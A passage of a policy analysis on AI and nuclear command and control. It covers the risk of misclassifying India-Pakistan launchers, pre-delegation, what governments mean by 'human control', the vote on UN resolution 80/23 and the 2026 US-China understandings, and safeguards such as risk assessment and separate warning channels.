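India would need to know whether a Pakistani launcher it had found carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan's Nasr missile and Babur cruise missile, like Russia's Iskander, can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. India could use a model to look for indirect signs of a nuclear warhead, such as extra guards, unusual convoys or radio silence.

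Suppose that 5 of 100 deployed launchers carry nuclear warheads, and a model classifies 90 percent of each kind correctly. On average, it will label 14 launchers as nuclear, but only four or five of those will actually carry nuclear warheads. An Indian government that saw 14 could believe that Pakistan was preparing a much larger nuclear attack than it was. The model also has about a 41 percent chance of labeling at least one nuclear launcher as conventional. India might then destroy that launcher in what Indian officers considered a conventional strike, while Pakistan saw an attack on its nuclear forces.

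A model meant to tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones would have poor training data. Russia has fired many Iskanders at Ukraine, all with conventional warheads, so a model trained on those launches could learn what a conventional launch looks like but would have no example of a nuclear one and little basis for recognising it. If Pakistan sent out conventional Nasrs as decoys, it might also deliberately copy the signs of a nuclear convoy.

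When India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan on 9 March 2022, the outcome was better than this reasoning might suggest. Pakistan tracked the missile, waited for it to land and did not retaliate. The Diplomat notes that India does not describe the BrahMos as nuclear-armed but that others usually class it as nuclear-capable. The accident involved one missile in peacetime and, as far as is known, no AI. During a war, with dozens of missiles in the air, Pakistani officers would have had much more reason to assume the worst.

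States could reduce this danger without better software. If Pakistan kept conventional Fatah missiles under a separate command, at separate bases and on visibly different launchers, India could more easily distinguish them from nuclear ones. Pakistan may not want to do this, because it would lose some of the ambiguity that protects its nuclear launchers.

### Could AI keep control with the leadership?

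Most hopefully, AI could reduce the need to pre-delegate. Pakistan says its National Command Centre has a "fully automated" support system that shows leaders the current state of all their strategic forces. That system may not use AI, and as described it tracks Pakistan's own forces, not enemy tanks. But a model that combined drone video, radar and reports from the front could show leaders where an enemy column is now instead of where it was half an hour ago. They could then choose the target as well as decide whether to fire, leaving the local commander only to carry out the order.

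AI could also help messages get through by finding working routes in a damaged network or detecting jamming. The Diplomat suggests that software could detect unauthorised use of a weapon, issue a warning and trigger a fail-safe. Pakistan's locks are already meant to prevent unauthorised launch, so this software would mostly add protection against an insider who had obtained a code or found a way around the locks.

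A fail-safe could also disable a weapon by mistake, or because India had hacked it, leaving Pakistan unable to use the weapon when it wanted to. Commanders who feared this might ask for a way to switch the fail-safe off. If they got one, the leadership would again have to trust the officer in the field.

There is no published case of AI reducing pre-delegation, so this possibility has less support than the others. It also depends on communications surviving. If India cut every link to a corps headquarters, leaders in Islamabad could not send the officer there a code, however well they understood the battlefield. If they prepared for that by giving the officer authority in advance, they would still be pre-delegating, even with AI.

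### Whether a large tactical arsenal is worth having

AI weakens the case for a large Indian arsenal of tactical nuclear weapons. India has stronger conventional forces than Pakistan and can afford more drones, satellites and accurate missiles, so it is well placed to destroy battlefield targets without nuclear weapons. The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026) reports that India has an estimated 190 warheads. India would need 141 five-kiloton weapons to destroy 500 dispersed tanks, almost three-quarters of that total.

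Karnad's case for smaller yields is still a reasonable argument for a few low-yield warheads. Kapur points out that using one of India's existing large weapons near the border could spread radioactive fallout over India itself, whereas a smaller one would do less harm. Since India would use nuclear weapons only after Pakistan had, it could keep the smaller ones away from the front, on missiles with a longer range than Nasr's, and would not need to pre-delegate launch authority.

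China is a harder case for India because China has stronger conventional forces and is ahead in AI. Kapur suggests that small nuclear weapons could block mountain passes against a Chinese attack. But India would be using them first, so it would have to station them near the border and probably delegate some authority to use them in advance. Chinese drones and satellites would then threaten Indian launchers much as Indian ones threaten Pakistan's Nasr missiles. AI gives India a reason to fear Chinese conventional strength, but it also makes stationing nuclear weapons near the border a more dangerous response.

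AI could give Pakistan more reason to want tactical nuclear weapons, but its plutonium supply could limit how many it builds. If AI widens India's conventional advantage, Pakistani leaders will feel a greater need for nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. They might also respond to better tracking by building more launchers. If they wanted eight Nasr warheads to survive, one for each Indian brigade, and expected to lose 80 percent, they would need 40 warheads on separate launchers. At eight kilograms each, these would take 320 kilograms of plutonium, far more than Ahmed estimated Pakistan had in total in 2016.

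Pakistan could get most of the deterrent effect from a few low-yield warheads on longer-range missiles, which it could keep farther from the border and under tighter control. Conventional missiles and anti-tank weapons would do more of the fighting. Ahmed's figures already made a large Nasr force look like a poor use of scarce plutonium, and AI that found launchers faster would make it a worse one. Pakistan may still build a large force if its leaders think India is frightened by the number of launchers it sees, or by the thought that a local commander might fire.

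## Human control: what states have promised and what it covers

Governments usually promise "human control" when they discuss AI and nuclear weapons, without specifying which human they mean, which steps that person controls or how long the person has to think. Much of what they have promised is therefore compatible with pre-delegation, which lets a human commander at the local level fire a nuclear weapon without asking the national leadership.

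### Three promises under one phrase

Governments and analysts use "human control" for at least three promises. The list runs from the easiest to keep to the hardest.

- No automatic launch: no machine can fire a nuclear weapon unless a person acts.
- Human approval: a person with the authority to decide approves each use.
- Human scrutiny: people can question everything that led to the recommendation, including the data, the forecasts and the options that software discarded.

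A leader might approve a machine's recommendation to retaliate two minutes after receiving it. A human would have given approval and no machine would have launched anything, but at 250 words a minute, a typical reading speed, the leader could have read only about 500 words, or one page. If a model had condensed 600 reports into two pages, the leader would have read half of the summary and none of the reports. Even the seven minutes in Blair's timetable would allow only about 1,750 words, with no time left to talk to anyone. Because a leader has so little time in a missile attack, other people have to test the software in peacetime and check its output as the crisis develops.

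In a system like Perimeter, a bunker crew automatically receives authority to launch when sensors indicate nuclear explosions and the leadership stops communicating. If the crew fires as ordered, the launch is not automatic, because people carried it out, but it is less clear that a human approved it. American missile crews also obey without judging the order, but a president has judged the situation first. In the bunker, sensor readings take the place of that judgement. If the crew must obey and cannot check the sensors, humans wrote the rule and carry it out, but nobody judges whether the situation calls for a launch.

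In the last case, software ranks fifty possible responses and shows a planner only the top ten. The president chooses freely among those the planner passes on, but neither of them sees the other forty.

| Case | No automatic launch | Human approval | Human scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader approves in two minutes | Kept | Kept | Broken, unless staff have already checked the advice |
| Crew obeys an automatic transfer of authority | Kept | Doubtful, if the crew may not refuse | Broken |
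| Planner sees only the top-ranked options | Kept | Kept | Broken, unless the planner can see the rest |

None of these cases breaks the promise against automatic launch, though in each of them a machine's mistake could lead to nuclear war.

### What nuclear states have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promises in 2022. That year's US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes those words.

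The key word is "informing", because it covers the warnings, forecasts and options that come before a decision. On a generous reading, these statements promise human scrutiny, but each government decides for itself which actions are "critical". A government could say that using a model to sort satellite images is not critical because an analyst checks some of the results. "Involvement" is also a low standard, which one operator could meet by clicking through a list of alerts.

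On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This commitment covers only the decision itself. Both governments could use AI models to write the warning, the forecast and the list of options and still keep their word, as long as a person made the choice.

In one respect, though, the Biden-Xi wording is stronger than a promise about AI alone, because it covers any machine, even though the two leaders were discussing military AI. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, count as AI only systems trained on large datasets, not those that follow pre-programmed rules. By that definition, a pledge that "AI will not launch nuclear weapons" would permit an automatic trigger built from 1980s electronics. Prakash Menon's proposed declaration for India and the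 US Senate committee's draft ban on AI launch decisions both have this gap, unless lawyers define AI to include systems that follow fixed rules.

India has since said that humans would take the decision, and Pakistan has called for human control over nuclear weapons. Russia, Israel and North Korea have made no comparable public promise.

### Resolution 80/23

Mexico wanted a standard for every nuclear state. It began consultations in July 2025 and submitted a draft resolution in October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, the sponsors listed in the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The General Assembly adopted the draft on 1 December as resolution 80/23.

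The Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over their nuclear command systems, whether or not those systems use AI. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming this and stating that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It invited them to report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies and placed the subject on the agenda of its next session. The resolution is not legally binding.

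Taken literally, the resolution's demand covers every radar, satellite link and radio in the system, not just the decision to fire, which gives it the widest scope of any of these commitments. But it also gives officials the least idea of what they would have to do, because the Assembly did not define control or oversight. Switzerland voted in favour, but its delegate complained that the text ignored what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

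### Who voted against it, and why

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) and Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

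Russia gave the fullest explanation, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate argued that the nuclear uses of AI belong in wider talks on strategic stability, mainly among nuclear-armed states. The delegate also said the resolution was premature because states share no definition of AI or of human control, and any commitment would be open to many interpretations.

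The three cases above show that the point about definitions is sound. But it is a better reason to negotiate definitions than to vote against a text in which the Assembly asked states to develop "common understandings". Russia could also have made the same narrow promise about the decision itself as China and the United States, without waiting for a definition of AI.

France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, according to RSIS, and China abstained for similar reasons. The text does omit them, and the only benefits it mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification. Japan also abstained over the balance between risks and opportunities, while Australia shared the concern but voted in favour. The vote was awkward for France and Britain because the Assembly had quoted their own promise with approval.

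Pakistan said that the resolution dealt only with command systems and missed other risks involving AI and nuclear weapons, and that it ignored differences in how states run those systems and how much they disclose. India's reasons for abstaining, including its objection to stigmatising a technology, were similar to those of the Western states.

The other opponents' motives are harder to establish. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists no explanation of vote from Argentina, Burundi, Israel or North Korea. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) shows that a much-quoted American complaint about "centralized control over a critical technology" was about a separate resolution on military AI in general.

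Some supporters had doubts about the details. A paragraph in the preamble warned that AI's technical limitations could lead to the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In a separate vote, 104 states supported that paragraph, fourteen fewer than supported the whole resolution. Switzerland abstained because the paragraph seemed to mix general digital faults with faults specific to AI.

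Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had made the original draft much less ambitious to seek agreement, and that the nuclear states had rejected it anyway. RSIS suggests that these states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. That seems likely, though some may simply have disliked discussing their command systems in a forum of 193 members.

### The understandings of late 2026

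Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent added that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

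The Trump-Xi understanding goes further than the Biden-Xi statement in that it covers conventional war. That could matter a great deal if, as seems likely, a fast conventional campaign is the main way AI would bring a nuclear decision closer. But people can be "involved" without being "in control", as the crew in the bunker is. Nobody has defined "major military action", and Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained the understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

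The two governments had put more practical commitments in writing after their Washington summit in September. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that they agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. A working telephone line might help more than a shared principle if a model misread an exercise as an attack.

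At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. They named early warning as one of the systems in which AI could raise the risks. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The call adds to the diplomatic pressure on those nine states, but it came only from states without nuclear weapons.

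| Date | Who agreed | What humans should control | Steps before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions | Included, if "critical" |
| November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not included |
| December 2025 | 118 UN members, none nuclear-armed | Whole nuclear command systems | Included |
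| November 2026 | United States, China (no written text) | Military decisions that use AI | Unclear |
| December 2026 | 75 parties to the ban treaty, none nuclear-armed | Nuclear weapons | Warning systems named as a risk |

### The case that the pledges are empty

A sceptic can argue as follows.

1. Leaders want to keep the power to use nuclear weapons. No government wants a machine to launch them, so promising not to build one costs nothing.
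2. Nobody can check the promise, because the software is secret and its owner can replace it in a day.
3. The real danger is bad advice, and the pledges that nuclear states have accepted hardly touch it.
4. The pledges may therefore do harm, by persuading the public that governments have dealt with the problem.

The votes on resolution 80/23 support much of this. China and the United States were willing to promise human control over the decision, but neither would vote for human control over the whole system, as one would expect if the narrow promise required them to give up little and the broad one required more.

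The third premise is also strong. In July 2026 remarks published in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, quoted the head of US Strategic Command as having said in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". This is a clear change in tone from the previous commander, who had spoken in 2025 of a gap to bridge before AI entered nuclear systems. Strategic Command also has conventional missions, so the statement does not prove that a model now shapes nuclear warnings. But if one did, the Biden-Xi promise would not forbid it. Kimball warns that speed could weaken human oversight of the plans behind a decision as well as the decision.

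The first premise is less secure. By one account, Soviet officials approved an automatic trigger before a marshal rejected it, and Lowther and McGiffin think the United States may need an automated system of its own. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would launch it.

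A promise of human control that requires no change today may still restrain a government later. If new sensors made a government fear for its submarines, some of its officers might propose an automatic system. They would have to persuade their leader to break a public commitment, and opponents within the government could cite that commitment against them. This benefit is modest, and it depends on the government making the promise before it is tempted to automate.

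Defenders can also point to the talks that followed. Mexico could build on the sentence Biden and Xi had agreed on, and the General Assembly will now return to the subject. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) rightly calls the resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments, and no nuclear state has yet accepted a tighter rule because of it.

### Can anyone verify a pledge?

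A peaceful state would find it as hard to prove that it had not automated its nuclear weapons as an aggressor would to prove that it had. The peaceful state could show inspectors a launch circuit that only a hand-turned key can close, but they would learn only how that circuit worked on that day. They could not rule out a second circuit elsewhere, and no nuclear state is likely to let foreigners search its command posts.

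Evidence of a violation would probably come from people with inside knowledge. Blair's account of Perimeter relied on such people and appeared eight years after the system entered service. A delay that long would make the evidence useless to a rival worried about a crisis this month, but the risk of eventual exposure may still deter a government that expects to stay in power longer than that.

A government may not know whether it is keeping the scrutiny promise. In the earlier example of a model that mistook fuel trucks for missile launchers, nobody in the room knew that a model was involved. If the president's own advisers missed this, a foreign inspector would be unlikely to discover it.

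A government can at least test its own staff by planting, say, 20 serious errors in a model's assessments during exercises and counting how many the staff notice before the advice reaches the leader. If they catch only four, human review provides little protection. If they catch all 20, the result is encouraging, but their true success rate could still be as low as about 86 percent at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. The staff would also have to be as tired and hurried as in a real crisis, or the exercise would understate automation bias.

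### Making control real

States must turn "a broad political principle into operational safeguards", as an article summary in the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) puts it. Several proposals would do part of this, at different times.

Risk assessment takes place before a system enters service. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing a model with its operators. A good assessment would also compare the model with simpler remedies, such as more analysts or a better display. But an assessment covers only the version tested. If a company updates its model every month and the assessment takes six months, officials will approve a version that is six updates old. They would have to either keep using that version and give up later improvements, or repeat the tests after each update.

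Isabelle Williams proposes periodic fail-safe reviews after adoption, in which an independent team looks for ways weapons could be used by accident or without authority. The team could examine all three cases, including the orders given to the crew in the bunker, and could find uses of a model that its designers never intended. But if reviews happen every five years, a fault that appears just after one could last for nearly five years.

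Separate warning channels protect leaders during an alarm. One model or team would interpret the satellite data and another the radar data, each without access to the other's conclusion until it had reached its own. This guards against Lin's scenario, in which a single model misclassifies an exercise as an attack. It would most help the leader with two minutes, who can grasp "the satellites report an attack and the radars do not" in a few seconds. However, it slightly raises the chance of failing to detect a real attack. Separate channels also don't help the planner, whose problem is missing options, or anyone judging an enemy's intentions.

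A labelling rule would help advisers notice when two agencies had relied on the same model. Each assessment could state which models contributed to it and which sources they used, and planning software could display the options it had ranked low. A label takes seconds to read, but a list of forty discarded options takes much longer, so the rule suits a crisis lasting days better than one lasting minutes.

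| Safeguard | When it works | Case it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before adoption | Leader and planner | Covers only the version tested |
| Fail-safe review | Every few years | Crew in the bunker | Faults can last until the next review |
| Separate warning channels | During an alarm | Leader with two minutes | No help with intentions or options |
| Labels and discarded options | During a long crisis | Planner | Takes time to read |

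For the leader with two minutes, the best combination is probably risk assessment with separate channels, because both take effect before the leader has to read anything. The bunker crew needs new orders more than better software. Their government could require them to confirm the explosions through a source the system does not control, and explicitly allow them to refuse. That would make retaliation a little less certain, which is presumably why a government that wanted such a system might object.

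Most of these safeguards do not depend on trusting a rival, so governments can adopt them without an inspection regime. If the United States keeps its satellite and radar assessments separate, it is less likely to fire on a false alarm, whatever China does with its own. Governments can also describe these safeguards to each other in general terms without revealing code. Agreements matter more where restraint could put a state at a disadvantage. A government that refuses to launch before radar confirms an attack may lose missiles that a rival without that rule would have fired, so it has more reason to want its rival to adopt the rule too.
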